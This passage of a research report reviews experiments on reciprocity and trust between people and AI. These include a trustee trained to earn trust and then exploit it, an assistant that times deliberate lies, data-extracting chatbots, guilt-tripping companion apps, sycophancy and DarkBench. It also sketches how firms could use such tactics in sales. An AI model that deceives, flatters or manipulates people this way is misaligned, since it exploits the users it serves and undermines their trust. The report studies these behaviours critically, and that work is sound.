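| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI only 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and their average offer was no higher when the AI had a human beneficiary. Offers to the AI were still far above the 16 points a selfish person would offer. This was probably partly caution, because the AI could also reject a low offer.

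People refused the AI's offers less often when another participant might receive its points. The AI nearly always offered 40 points. People who refused could do no better, since even all 100 points at the next stage would be worth only 40 to them. Refusing therefore punished an unequal offer at their own expense. People refused 18 of 129 such offers when the AI's points went to nobody, and 3 of 126 when the points might go to another participant.

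Self-interest doesn't easily explain the drop. Participants in the group with a human beneficiary had their own points counted only half the time, so they lost less by refusing. But Fu and colleagues told people only that their own pay might depend on an AI's earnings, and left them to infer that the AI's points could go to somebody else. Most said they understood the rule, and many said it had little influence on them. Each group also had 26 people deciding about five times each, so a few stubborn individuals could account for much of the difference.

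Earlier ultimatum games reviewed by Fu and colleagues had partly similar results. Ozkes et al. (2024) found that people treated human and algorithmic opponents much the same overall, but were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. Borthakur et al. (2025) found that people rejected unfavourable offers from AI more often than comparable offers from humans. In Osaka there was no such difference overall, and in the last five rounds people were more likely to reject unfair offers from humans than from AI. The Osaka result may hold only for mild unfairness, since the AI there almost always offered 40.

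### Cooperation after a conversation

Unlike an AI seller, the AI players in Osaka and in Karpus and colleagues' games did not chat with anyone. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people talk to GPT-5.2 while playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The 234 participants played seven matches, and each match had an 80% chance of continuing after every round, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

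Without conversation, people cooperated with the AI in 49% of rounds. A chat before the first round raised cooperation to 84%, and chatting before every round made almost no further difference. People who chatted with another human before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points less than those who chatted with the AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Much of this cooperation could have been strategic. A player earned 30 points from a round in which both cooperated, 37 from defecting against a cooperative partner, and 17 when both defected. Against a partner that answers defection with defection, someone who always cooperates can expect 150 points over a match, while someone who always defects can expect 105. Even a selfish person would therefore cooperate if they trusted the AI to keep cooperating.

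People's strategies seemed to depend on the partner. When they could chat before every round, about 40% of those playing a human played tit-for-tat, copying the partner's last move. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that nobody did this with the AI, and that 40% cooperated with it whatever it did, compared with 15% of those playing a human.

An AI counterparty could profit from unconditional cooperation, because it could cheat, keep the proceeds and cheat again. But the experiment did not show that people would tolerate repeated cheating. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people had few occasions to retaliate, and unconditional cooperation looks the same as tit-for-tat until someone defects. Across the experiment, when a partner defected, people carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

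### What makes people repay a machine

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Fogg and Nass compared a computer that had helped with one that hadn't, while Karpus and colleagues compared an AI with a person. People can favour a helpful machine over other machines and still give it less than they would give a person.

How much people repay a machine might depend on whether they believe it is human, whether another person benefits from the repayment, or whether repaying it requires so little that they do it out of habit.

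People are more likely to cooperate with a machine if they believe it is human, but this belief isn't necessary. In Dvorak's games, people cooperated normally when they were unsure whether they were dealing with a human or a machine, and other bots have lost their advantage in winning cooperation once people learned they were bots. However, Fogg and Nass's participants knew that they were helping a computer, and most people who had chatted with GPT-5.2 cooperated with it.

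People in Osaka were less willing to punish the AI when another person could benefit from its earnings. A human beneficiary wasn't enough to restore cooperation in Dvorak's study, where a real person received the money that ChatGPT earned, or in the repeated games at Jaume I. These results may be compatible, because refusing an offer in Osaka destroys money that might have gone to someone else, whereas defecting in a prisoner's dilemma earns the defector more. People may care enough about a stranger to avoid destroying that money, but not enough to give up money of their own. The offers in Osaka fit this explanation, since people gave the AI no more on average when somebody else could benefit.

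One possible explanation is that people return a machine's favour out of habit when they have to give up little to do so. This fits the contrast between the older computer experiments and the later games fairly well. Fogg and Nass's participants repaid the computer with about 44 extra seconds of easy work, while those in the trust game had to give up 60 cents out of a possible $2. But the Utah students did not repay a helpful computer even though they would have given up very little. None of these experiments tested the explanation directly by keeping the machine the same and varying how much people had to give up to repay it.

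In their review of this research, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) distinguish responding to what a partner does from feeling obliged to repay it. A person may cooperate with an AI because it is reliable, much as she returns to a cash machine that works, without feeling that she owes it anything. In a repeated game, that is enough to keep her cooperating. In a game played only once, when she already has the money, only something like obligation or generosity would make her give it up, and two thirds of the people the AI had trusted kept it.

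The distinction doesn't explain every result. At Jaume I, people treated artificial agents worse in repeated games and no differently in single ones, the opposite of what it would suggest. Conversation may be part of the reason, given its large effect on cooperation with GPT-5.2. Anwar and Georgalos also cite Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov, who found that communication increased cooperation with language models even in single games. If conversation is part of the reason, experiments with silent AI players may understate how well people would treat a talkative sales assistant.

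### What this means for a firm's AI seller

A commercial AI seller earns money for a firm. Karpus and colleagues came closest to testing this situation when they told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. In the trust game, these participants still exploited the AI. Knowing that the shop gets the money therefore probably won't make customers feel much more obliged to an AI sales assistant.

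Naming a person who benefits might make more difference. Karpus and colleagues point out that paying an institution differs from benefiting a particular individual, and the human beneficiary in Osaka was a fellow participant. A firm could try to use this by having its assistant mention that a sale counts towards a local employee's bonus. If the Osaka result carried over, the remark would do more to get customers to accept a mediocre price than to get them to volunteer extra money.

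The tactic can still be profitable when people feel less obliged to return favours from software, because those favours cost so little to provide. Suppose a salesperson gives each of 100 customers an hour of free help, at a cost of $20 each, and 30 of them feel obliged to buy a protection plan that earns the shop $100. The shop earns $3,000 and spends $2,000, leaving $1,000. If software gives the help instead, and customers repay it at the lower rate in Karpus and colleagues' trust game, only about 14 will buy. But if that help costs a cent per customer, the shop earns $1,400 and spends $1, leaving $1,399.

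A seller may not need to offer extra help. Fogg and Nass advised designers that a system's existing work "might simply be framed" to evoke reciprocity. The searches in their experiment and in Utah were staged, and the 22-second wait in Utah made a prepared answer look like effort. An online shop can do the same with a progress bar.

People who feel little obligation to software can still be exploited if they trust it first, for example by paying a deposit or telling an AI sales assistant the most they can afford. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, 78% of first players trusted an AI with their money and 74% trusted a person. Participants in Dvorak's study were warier, but only when they knew that ChatGPT was making the decisions.

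## An algorithm trained to win trust and then stop repaying it

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes software trained to play the trustee in a repeated trust game and keep as much money as it could. The software repaid people well at first, then cut its repayments sharply. The experiment is still the clearest direct demonstration that a machine can learn to profit from people who trust it first. It predates the wide use of chatbots, and the software could not talk.

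### Ten rounds of trust

The game ran for ten rounds, and a human investor started each one with a fresh 20 units. The algorithm, as trustee, could return 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled investment.

Suppose an investor sends all 20 units, which become 60. If the trustee repays half, both have 30. Encouraged, she sends 20 again, and this time the trustee repays nothing. Over the two rounds the trustee earns 90 units and she earns 30, which is 10 fewer than if she had never sent anything.

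An investor can still come out ahead if the trustee betrays her in the end. She gains 10 units in a round when the trustee repays half and loses 20 when it keeps everything, so two good rounds offset one bad one. If she sends everything each time and gets eight good rounds and two bad ones, she finishes with 240 units, more than the 200 she would have had by sending nothing. The trustee has to cut its repayments early and still keep her investing to leave her worse off.

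### How the researchers trained it

An algorithm of this kind learns by trial and error, and the researchers considered training it for between 200,000 and a million steps. People are too slow for that, so the researchers first built a simulated investor and trained the trustee against it.

To build the simulation, the researchers recruited 232 people online to play against a trustee that chose its repayments at random. They then fitted a recurrent neural network, a program that reads events in order and keeps a running summary of them, to the participants' choices. After each round, the network took in what the person had just invested and received, then assigned a probability to each of five ranges for the next investment, from 0–4 units up to 17–20.

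Training adjusted the network to make this total as small as possible, added up over every person and round:

−log(probability the network gave to the choice the person actually made)

A choice adds 0.69 to the total if the network gave it a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if the network gave it only 10%. The network therefore improves by giving higher probabilities to the choices people actually make. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan report in *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that the best version for this game had only three cells, so it summarised a person's history in three numbers.

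In the data, people generally invested more after the trustee had returned a larger share in the previous round, a habit that a trustee could use. Investing this way gained them nothing with a random trustee, because one repayment did not predict the next.

The second step was to train the trustee by reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to favour the actions that lead to more reward. In each round, the trustee received the network's summary of the investor, its prediction, the latest investment and the round number. It then estimated the expected reward over the rest of the game for each of the five possible repayments.

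The profit-maximising version, called MAX, received this reward in each round:

3 × investment − repayment

The trustee always earns the most in any single round by repaying nothing. MAX repays only because its estimates also cover later rounds. For example, suppose an investor has sent 20 units with one more round to come. If the trustee keeps all 60 and she then sends only 4, it collects another 12, for a total of 72. If it returns 30 and she sends 20 again, it can keep 30 now and all 60 in the last round, for a total of 90.

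Finally, MAX played against 209 new people. The network now followed each real person's choices instead of predicting imaginary investors, and passed its summary to the trustee. The trustee could therefore treat a cautious investor and a bold one differently in the same round.

Dezfouli and colleagues point out that this method suits situations where ordinary behavioural data already exist. A firm with records of how customers respond to discounts or favours could in principle train a seller on a simulation of them, and customers would notice nothing until the finished version went live. Such records would be messier than ten investments chosen from the same menu, but a large shop would have far more data than 232 people playing ten rounds each.

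### What MAX learned to do

MAX started with high repayments and then reduced them sharply. It repaid nothing in the last round, as reputation theory predicts for a selfish trustee.

MAX was especially generous to wary investors, returning up to 75% of the tripled sum when someone sent only about 20% of her money early in the game. At that rate, an investor who sends 4 of her 20 units gets back 9, more than double what she risked. Winning trust this way takes the fewest units when the investor has risked little, since returning 75% to someone who had sent all 20 would take 45. If the 9 units persuade the wary investor to send 12 next time instead of 4, the trustee receives an extra 24.

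MAX earned significantly more from people than a random trustee or the version that the researchers trained to be fair. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which later applied the same method to language models, reports that MAX earned 273 units from people. A random trustee keeps half of the tripled money on average, so it would earn that much only if investors sent 182 of their 200 units.

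An investor who sent S units in total got back all but 273 of the 3S units the trustee received, so she finished with (200 − S) + (3S − 273), or 2S − 73. She lost money overall if she sent fewer than about 137 units, or 68% of her 200. In the one-off games described earlier, investors typically sent 50% to 60%. At those rates, the average investor would have finished with between 127 and 167 units, compared with 200 for sending nothing.

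MAX could have earned more by dealing honestly. If an investor sends everything in every round and the trustee always returns half, each earns 300 units. MAX earned less, presumably because people hold some money back even from a trustee who repays them. A machine that maximises profit may therefore exploit people partly because they are already cautious.

### The same method with a fair objective

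The researchers trained a second trustee, called FAIR, by the same method but with a different reward. It received no reward until the last round, then a penalty equal to the gap between its total earnings and the investor's. If the investor finished with 220 units and the trustee with 180, the penalty was 40.

FAIR played against 155 people and ended with a smaller gap than MAX or the random trustee. Both sides also earned a lot, according to Zhang and colleagues, and people kept investing heavily even though the share FAIR repaid started to fall in the third round.

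That outcome was better than the reward required, because equal earnings can also be low ones. The repayment that would make both sides equal in a single round depends on how much the investor sends:

| Units sent | Share of the tripled sum returned | What each side has |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 15 |
| 10 | 33% | 20 |
| 15 | 44% | 25 |
| 20 | 50% | 30 |

In the first row, the trustee keeps everything and the result counts as perfectly fair, although the investor has lost 5 units. She gains from a perfectly fair result only if she sends more than 10. If she sends less than 5, she stays ahead of the trustee even when the trustee returns nothing, so FAIR could not close the gap without getting her to send more.

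It did this much as MAX did, with generous early repayments to people who sent little. An investor would therefore have struggled to tell in the first few rounds which of the two she was facing. A customer who judges an AI seller by how well it has treated her so far has the same problem.

### Small stakes and no conversation

Participants had little reason to be careful. They received 40 cents for taking part plus a cent for each unit they earned, so losing everything in a round cost them 20 cents. People may guard their savings more closely.

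The trustee also had no way to explain a poor repayment or promise a better one. A version that could talk might earn more, given how much conversation raised cooperation with GPT-5.2. But conversation would also let people ask awkward questions, and the experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Investors could protect themselves by sending nothing, but they could not end the game or take their money to another trustee. This gives the algorithm an advantage over a shop, whose dissatisfied customers can usually go elsewhere. The experiment is probably closer to a scam, because a victim who believes she has found a friend or an investment adviser may feel less free to leave.

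It is also unclear who participants thought they were dealing with, because the paper doesn't say what the researchers told them about the trustee. CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency where Dezfouli worked, said in a news release that participants "played games against a computer", but they may not have known this at the time. The uncertainty may matter less for investors than for people repaying a favour, because first players in Karpus and colleagues' trust game trusted an AI about as often as a person.

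People's beliefs about a machine's aims could matter more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) used a one-off trust game in which the researchers told investors that the AI trustee was trying to maximise its own points. Nobody has tested whether such a warning would protect people from MAX, whose early behaviour would seem to contradict it.

### Did it need to be so clever?

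A simple program that returns half for six rounds and then keeps everything might have worked nearly as well as the trained algorithm. Dezfouli and colleagues compared MAX with a random trustee and a fair one, so their results do not show how much the training added.

Some simple rules do fail. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched people with opponents that followed either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortionate opponents did better than each person they played against but earned less than the generous ones. People punished them by refusing to cooperate fully, even though this reduced their own earnings. MAX avoided some of this resistance by being generous first, but a simple rule can do the same.

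A different task in the same paper offers some evidence that the training picked up specifically human habits. People repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen, and an algorithm decided when each square would give a reward. The algorithm was designed to make people prefer one square, although it had to assign 25 rewards to each. An algorithm trained on simulated people got them to choose its preferred square 76% of the time. Against a standard learning program, the same algorithm's rate was 55%, barely better than chance.

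With 157 real people, the figure was 70%. The algorithm mostly placed rewards on the unwanted square when people were unlikely to choose it, so they never saw those rewards.

This result also raises doubts about how far the trust experiment is about reciprocity. People choosing squares had no favour to return, yet the algorithm could steer them by controlling when their choices were rewarded. Investors may likewise have sent MAX more money because sending it had just been profitable, not because they wanted to return a favour. Both explanations predict that investments rise after a good repayment. Telling some investors that dice had set the repayments, as Falk and colleagues did in their experiment, would help to distinguish between them.

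The distinction matters for predicting what else such an algorithm could do, though not to the investor who loses her money. If MAX relied only on people's expectation of profit, we can infer little from its success about whether software could get them to overpay out of a sense of obligation.

### Profits from a minority

An average can also hide large differences between people. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) describes two AI agents trained on about 104,000 decisions by human pairs in a bidding contest. One imitated typical human play, and the other was an optimised version. Over 30 rounds against people, the optimised agent earned 171 points on average and the imitator lost 12. But the optimised agent's median was −85 and the imitator's was −102, so both lost points in most games, and the optimised agent made its profit from a minority of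 opponents.

A seller could do well in the same way even if most customers resisted, and better still if it knew in advance which ones wouldn't. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, studied manipulation through rewards in two tasks, including a choice between two options like the squares. People's behavior beforehand predicted how susceptible they would be, with a correlation of magnitude 0.60, and 36% resisted. Neither study involved a trust game, so it remains unclear whether people who overtrust a trustee are as easy to identify.

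### An assistant that tracks trust

MAX used three numbers that helped to predict investments, but none of them measured trust itself. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) modelled trust more directly, in an assistant that tried to make people's decisions worse.

Seventy-five students played a trivia game in teams of three, with an AI assistant as a fourth member. After discussing each question, the players divided influence among themselves and the assistant, and the team scored more points when it gave influence to whoever was right. For the first ten rounds, the assistant was right 75% of the time and didn't try to do harm. In the next 15, it sometimes misled the team on purpose, choosing when to do so by predicting how the team's trust would change.

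One version predicted trust with a formula from earlier psychological research. In its simplest form, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, expected trust is:

(1 + right answers) ÷ (2 + right answers + wrong answers)

An assistant with two right answers and no wrong ones has a trust level of 75%, which falls to 60% after one mistake. An assistant with eight right and two wrong also has a trust level of 75%, but another mistake lowers its level only to 69%. If people judge trust this way, a long good record makes each later lie less damaging to the liar.

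The formula was worse at predicting how players divided their influence than the assumption that they gave everyone an equal share. The version of the assistant that used the formula did not lower scores significantly, but a version that used a neural network fitted to players' actual behaviour did (p < 0.01). Players gave the assistant less influence as its mistakes accumulated, but by then it had already lowered their scores.

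There were only 25 teams, and none had an assistant that was wrong equally often but at random moments, so the wrong answers themselves, rather than their timing, may have caused some of the damage. The assistant also exploited players' trust in its knowledge rather than their reciprocity, since they had no favour to return. It made no money from the deception. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues also inferred people's hidden trust in an AI adviser, but used those estimates to time attacks meant to reduce it.

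Musaffar and colleagues expect their attack to be largely ineffective outside the laboratory, because the assistant has to know which answers were right, and real decisions rarely give such quick, clear feedback. This may be less of an obstacle for a seller, which finds out immediately whether a customer has bought something.

### When the machine gives first

In all these experiments, people either trusted the machine first or competed with it. No published study appears to have trained an AI to give first, as the furniture shop's assistant does, and then collect more than its gifts are worth.

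The closest example is a Google DeepMind experiment with a benevolent aim, reported in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025). An AI divided money from a common pool among four players. Each player could keep her share or return some of it, and the experimenters added 40% to the returned money, up to the pool's maximum size. If players returned too little, the pool ran out of money and the game ended.

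The researchers trained the AI against simulated players, much as Dezfouli and colleagues had trained MAX, but rewarded it for the total amount the players took home. In the main comparison, with 640 people, groups under the AI took home about 150% more than groups under the best of three simple rules for sharing the money. The AI adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. It often cut off players who returned little, but usually let them back in soon after.

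The experiment shows that a trained AI can give money away in a pattern that gets people to return more of it. A firm could copy the method and reward the AI for what it collects, minus the cost of its gifts. It is much less certain that people would give back more than they received. Koster and colleagues' players had a selfish reason to return money, because the money they returned grew and funded their later shares. A customer who buys an unnecessary protection plan to repay a floor plan gets no such benefit.

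## Gifts, free help and guilt in selling

A gift can influence a buyer even when she knows what it is for. Malmendier and Schmidt showed this with 356 students in Munich in *You Owe Me* (2012). The final version, published in 2017 in a journal of the American Economic Association (AEA), had 740 students, according to the AEA's summary for general readers, *You owe me* (2017). The detailed figures here are from the 2012 version.

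### A small gift and a worse product

In each round, a decision maker chose between two producers' products on behalf of a client. The products were lotteries with two equally likely payouts, which made them easy to compare. The decision maker earned 20 tokens whichever product she chose. The producer she bought from earned 16 tokens and the other earned nothing.

Before anyone saw the products, one of the producers received an extra token. He could keep it or give it to the decision maker, in which case the experimenters doubled it to two. Players changed partners every round, and the producers never learned what she chose, so she could not expect a reward for buying from the giver.

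When gifts were impossible, decision makers bought this producer's product 34% of the time. The share was below half because his product had the lower average payout in ten of the 20 rounds and the higher one in only four. It doubled to 68% when he gave the decision maker a gift and fell to 21% when he kept the token for himself.

In four rounds, the giver's product returned six points less on average than the competing product, and no client wanted it. Decision makers still bought it almost half the time after a gift, compared with less than 10% of the time when gifts were impossible. Keeping the token instead of giving it away hurt producers with the better product, who made the sale 56% of the time after keeping it, compared with 92% when nobody could give anything.

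Decision makers agreed almost unanimously that the producer wanted to influence them with the gift, and the producers said the same. Decision makers also estimated that they had chosen what the client wanted 64% of the time, which was almost exactly right.

The main version had only 24 decision makers, 15 of whom admitted that the gifts had strongly influenced them. Of these 15, ten strongly agreed that they liked the giver better, eight that he deserved the sale, and only three that they had felt obliged to buy. Gifts may therefore work at least as much through liking as through a sense of debt.

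These results are awkward for the formula described earlier, in which help counts for less when the giver expects something back. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that a gift makes the recipient care more about the giver's earnings, whatever his motive. In their model, she tries to make this sum as large as possible:

own payoff + (weight on each other person × that person's payoff), added up over everyone else

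Suppose she gives everyone else's tokens the same weight until a gift raises the giver's weight by 40%. Buying from him moves 16 tokens from his rival to him, which she now counts as a gain of 0.4 × 16 = 6.4. This is more than the client's loss of 6, so she buys the worse product. If she were spending her own money, she would count the loss of 6 in full but other people's money only in part. If she valued a stranger's token at a fifth of her own, the gain would shrink to 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.28, and she would not buy the worse product.

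Malmendier and Schmidt also ran a version without a client, in which decision makers bought for themselves. These decision makers chose the giver's product 55% of the time after receiving a gift and 29% of the time after a gift was withheld. When the giver's product was six points worse, fewer than 5% bought it.

Gifts still swayed people who were buying for themselves when the product was two points worse. But a buyer who receives two tokens and loses two points breaks even, so the giver has not exploited her. People largely stopped returning the favor when doing so would have left them clearly worse off. They could do this because they saw both lotteries in full, whereas a customer considering a fabric protection plan doesn't know what it will save her.

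### Disclosure and limits on gift size

Governments and companies often try to control gifts by requiring disclosure or capping their value. Neither had much effect in the Munich experiment. In one version, the client saw whether the producer had given a gift and which product the decision maker bought, but the decision maker still chose the giver's product 65% of the time.

This version had only 12 decision makers, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from disclosure. They bought the much worse product 25% of the time, about half as often as decision makers in the main version, but the difference was not statistically significant. The client also could not dismiss or punish a decision maker who had served him badly, and disclosure might work better when clients can.

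Tripling the gift made it less effective, and decision makers chose the giver's product only 50% of the time. In the final version, recipients of the larger gift were 22% less likely to favour the giver, AEA reports. Malmendier and Schmidt suggest that recipients may have taken the larger gift for granted, because producers almost always passed it on, and that it may also have looked more like a bribe.

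Larger gifts do not always backfire. Malmendier and Schmidt cite a field experiment by the economist Armin Falk, in which a charity sent letters to about 10,000 potential donors. A small gift in the envelope raised the number of donations by 17%, and a larger one by 75%. A cap on value may therefore help in some settings, but the Munich results suggest that gifts below the cap can still do harm.

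Sharing profits worked better. When clients gave decision makers a tenth of their profit, gifts no longer led them to buy the much worse product. But only about a quarter of clients offered to share. When a client could have shared his profit and didn't, decision makers who had received a gift bought the much worse product two thirds of the time.

### An employee with a company budget

An employee who buys for her firm is in much the same position as the decision maker. Suppose an office manager needs new printers. A supplier's AI assistant analyses her firm's printing costs for free and writes a report that she can show her boss. She then orders printers from this supplier for $6,000, although a rival offers equally good ones for $5,400. She has gained a useful report and spent none of her own money, but the supplier has exploited her firm, which paid $600 more than it had to.

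Suppliers already use gifts to influence buyers without AI. Schmidt told AEA that his father's employer, a chemical company, used to invite the people who chose pesticides for farmers' co-operatives to the Cologne carnival and put them up in a hotel. Software can do part of a buyer's job for her, which looks much less like a bribe. A company rule against gifts worth more than $50 would probably not stop a supplier from giving her a report that saved her a day's work and cost a few cents to produce.

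The Munich producers were people, so an AI that gives gifts might get less in return. The difference may matter little here, because the office manager gives up nothing of her own, and people may be more willing to repay a machine when they give up little by doing so. No published experiment appears to have tested an AI that gives gifts to a person spending someone else's money.

Free help may also lose its effect as it becomes common. In Malmendier and Schmidt's model, a gift matters only to the extent that it exceeds what the recipient expected. If every supplier's website offers a free cost analysis, buyers may feel little gratitude for one. But a supplier that doesn't offer one could lose sales, as the producers who kept their token did.

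### Which dark patterns rely on a debt

A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, to the designer's benefit. Many dark patterns involve something free or embarrassing, but reciprocity doesn't explain all of them. A customer can feel indebted only if she has received something and knows whom to thank. Several common designs don't meet that condition, or have a simpler explanation.

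| Design | Possible role of debt or guilt | Other reasons it may work |
|---|---|---|
| Free trial that turns into a paid subscription | She feels she should pay after a free month | She forgets to cancel, or cancelling is tedious |
| Free sample or upgrade she didn't ask for | She wants to repay the seller | The sample shows her that the product is good |
| Paid extra that the site has already put in her basket | None, because she has received nothing | She doesn't notice it |
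| Refusal button that insults her | Shame, but no debt unless the site has done her a favour | She misreads the button |

A firm or regulator could test whether customers pay out of gratitude or forgetfulness by sending them a reminder, with an easy way to cancel, the day before a free trial ends. Suppose 40 of every 100 trial users pay when they get no reminder, but only 10 pay when they get one. Inertia then accounts for 30 of the 40 sales. Gratitude can explain at most the other 10, and some of those customers probably just like the product.

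Designers call it confirm-shaming when the button for refusing an offer insults the customer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, give the example "No, I like paying full price". The label makes the customer call herself foolish, which is unpleasant whether or not the shop has ever helped her. The label would draw on reciprocity if it reminded her of a favour. After the free floor plan, for example, it could read "No, I only came for the free plan". A language model could tailor the label to each customer, based on what it had just done for her.

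### Exchanging confidences

Customers can also repay a seller with information. People tend to answer a personal confession with one of their own, and a shop can use what it learns to set a price or choose a sales pitch.

*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that people were more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer if it first disclosed something about itself, and if its questions became personal gradually. A second experiment found that such exchanges can affect how consumers behave in later dealings. *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) reports a similar pattern with a recommendation chatbot. The more deeply the chatbot disclosed, the more deeply users did, and the effect was stronger in conversations about COVID-19 than about films.

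Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested language models that deliberately collected personal data. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, which combined three models with four sets of instructions:

- **Benign:** the chatbot simply conversed.
- **Direct:** it openly asked for personal information at every turn.
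- **User benefits:** it answered the user's request first and then asked for information.
- **Reciprocal:** it did the same, but also showed empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences, validated the user's feelings and promised confidentiality.

The chatbots instructed to collect data obtained significantly more of it than the benign ones. The reciprocal approach was among the most effective, and people thought it posed little more risk to their privacy than the benign chatbot did.

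The experiment doesn't show that reciprocity caused the difference, despite the label. A user might say more because the chatbot seemed kind, because it promised confidentiality or because its stories made personal talk feel normal. The stories were about other people, so the chatbot wasn't really trading its own secrets for the user's. The user-benefits version came closer to doing a favour and asking for one in return, but Zhan and colleagues based it on the idea that people knowingly trade privacy for useful services.

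A chatbot can make up secrets about itself. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (Oh, Jung and colleagues, 2026), people discussed their career worries with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. One version had no persona, another made brief remarks such as saying it had felt the same way, and a third played a character with a life story built around the user's worry. For example, a computer science student might talk to a "26-year-old graduate" who had also struggled to find research work.

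Oh and colleagues analysed answers from 170 people and found that rapport was lowest when the chatbot had no persona and highest when it had the tailored character. People in the tailored group had also picked their character from five options, which may have made them like it more. The experiment measured how people felt about the chatbot but not what they gave it.

A person who confides in a customer takes a small risk, which is partly why the customer feels she should confide something in return. Software can invent a new confession for every customer without taking that risk. If the customer responds by mentioning a recent bonus, the shop learns something useful about what she can afford.

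### Flattery

Praise is a gift that is even easier to give. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or neutral feedback. The flattery group knew that the compliments had nothing to do with their work, but still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than the neutral group did. They responded much as the sincere-praise group did.

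As with the Munich gifts, people responded to a gesture even though they knew what lay behind it. But the computer never asked for anything in return, so the experiment shows that flattery earns goodwill, not that people reciprocate. The study was also small, with about 14 people in each group.

Language models flatter people too, often by agreeing with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had more than 2,400 people either imagine themselves in someone else's dispute or discuss one of their own with a model (Scientific American, *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). Those who received flattering answers became less willing to make amends with the other person, but trusted the model more and were keener to use it again.

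A firm could profit from that loyalty, but people may return to a flattering chatbot simply because they enjoy it, rather than out of reciprocity. To show reciprocity, an experimenter would have to let the chatbot ask people for something that benefits only its owner.

### Guilt when users say goodbye

Companion apps act as a friend or romantic partner. Some respond to a goodbye by making the user feel bad about leaving. De Freitas and colleagues measured how often this happens by having GPT-4o play the user in six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers recorded the app's reply.

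In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. For example, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at a secret or a treat, or implied that it would suffer. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced no manipulative replies, so a companion built on a language model doesn't have to be manipulative.

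De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Jessie gave either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
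| Says that it exists only for the user and needs her | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Complains that she is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demands an answer before she goes | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Describes grabbing her by the arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The most effective reply promised information and did not appeal to guilt. The pleading reply had the smallest effect of the five. De Freitas and colleagues also asked people how they had felt, and used the answers to estimate which emotions explained the extra messages. Curiosity and anger explained part of the increase, but guilt explained none. Many people wrote back because they wanted to hear the secret or to tell Jessie off.

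Good manners may have played a part. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which people replied after the manipulative message, and found that 43% of them answered politely. One user reassured a pleading Jessie that it had been "more than enough". Such courtesy resembles reciprocity, since people answer friendliness with friendliness even when they want to leave. But three quarters of the people who replied also repeated that they were going, so politeness gained the app little more than a message or two.

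The participants had talked with Jessie for only 15 minutes, which may be too short for guilt to develop. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues compared conversations of five and 15 minutes and found no difference in how well the reply worked, but they tested only the reply that promised more information. Nobody has shown how a pleading message affects a user who has confided in the same companion for a year.

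Guilt appeals can also drive customers away. A further 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The pleading reply scored 70 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic, the hint about one more thing to say, scored 43, so the firm could use it without apparent harm to its reputation.

### Testing language models for dark patterns

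*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 general-purpose language models for manipulative behaviours, or dark patterns. It used 660 prompts, each designed to draw out one of six patterns, and three other models judged the answers. On average, 48% of the answers contained the targeted pattern. The rate ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

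The category closest to reciprocity is user retention, which covers attempts to build a false sense of friendship. The judges found it in 77% of the relevant answers. Sycophancy, defined in the test as even slight dishonesty to reinforce a user's views, appeared in only 13%. The prompts invited bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users encounter it. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them.

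None of DarkBench's categories covers debt or guilt. Kran and colleagues mention that confirm-shaming may be common in models that sell subscriptions, but they didn't test for it. A model could therefore do well on DarkBench and still remind every customer how much free help it had given her, then ask her to buy. Testing this would require longer conversations, because a model has to do the user a favour before it can use that favour to press for a sale, and DarkBench takes only one answer to each prompt.

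### AI that steers purchases

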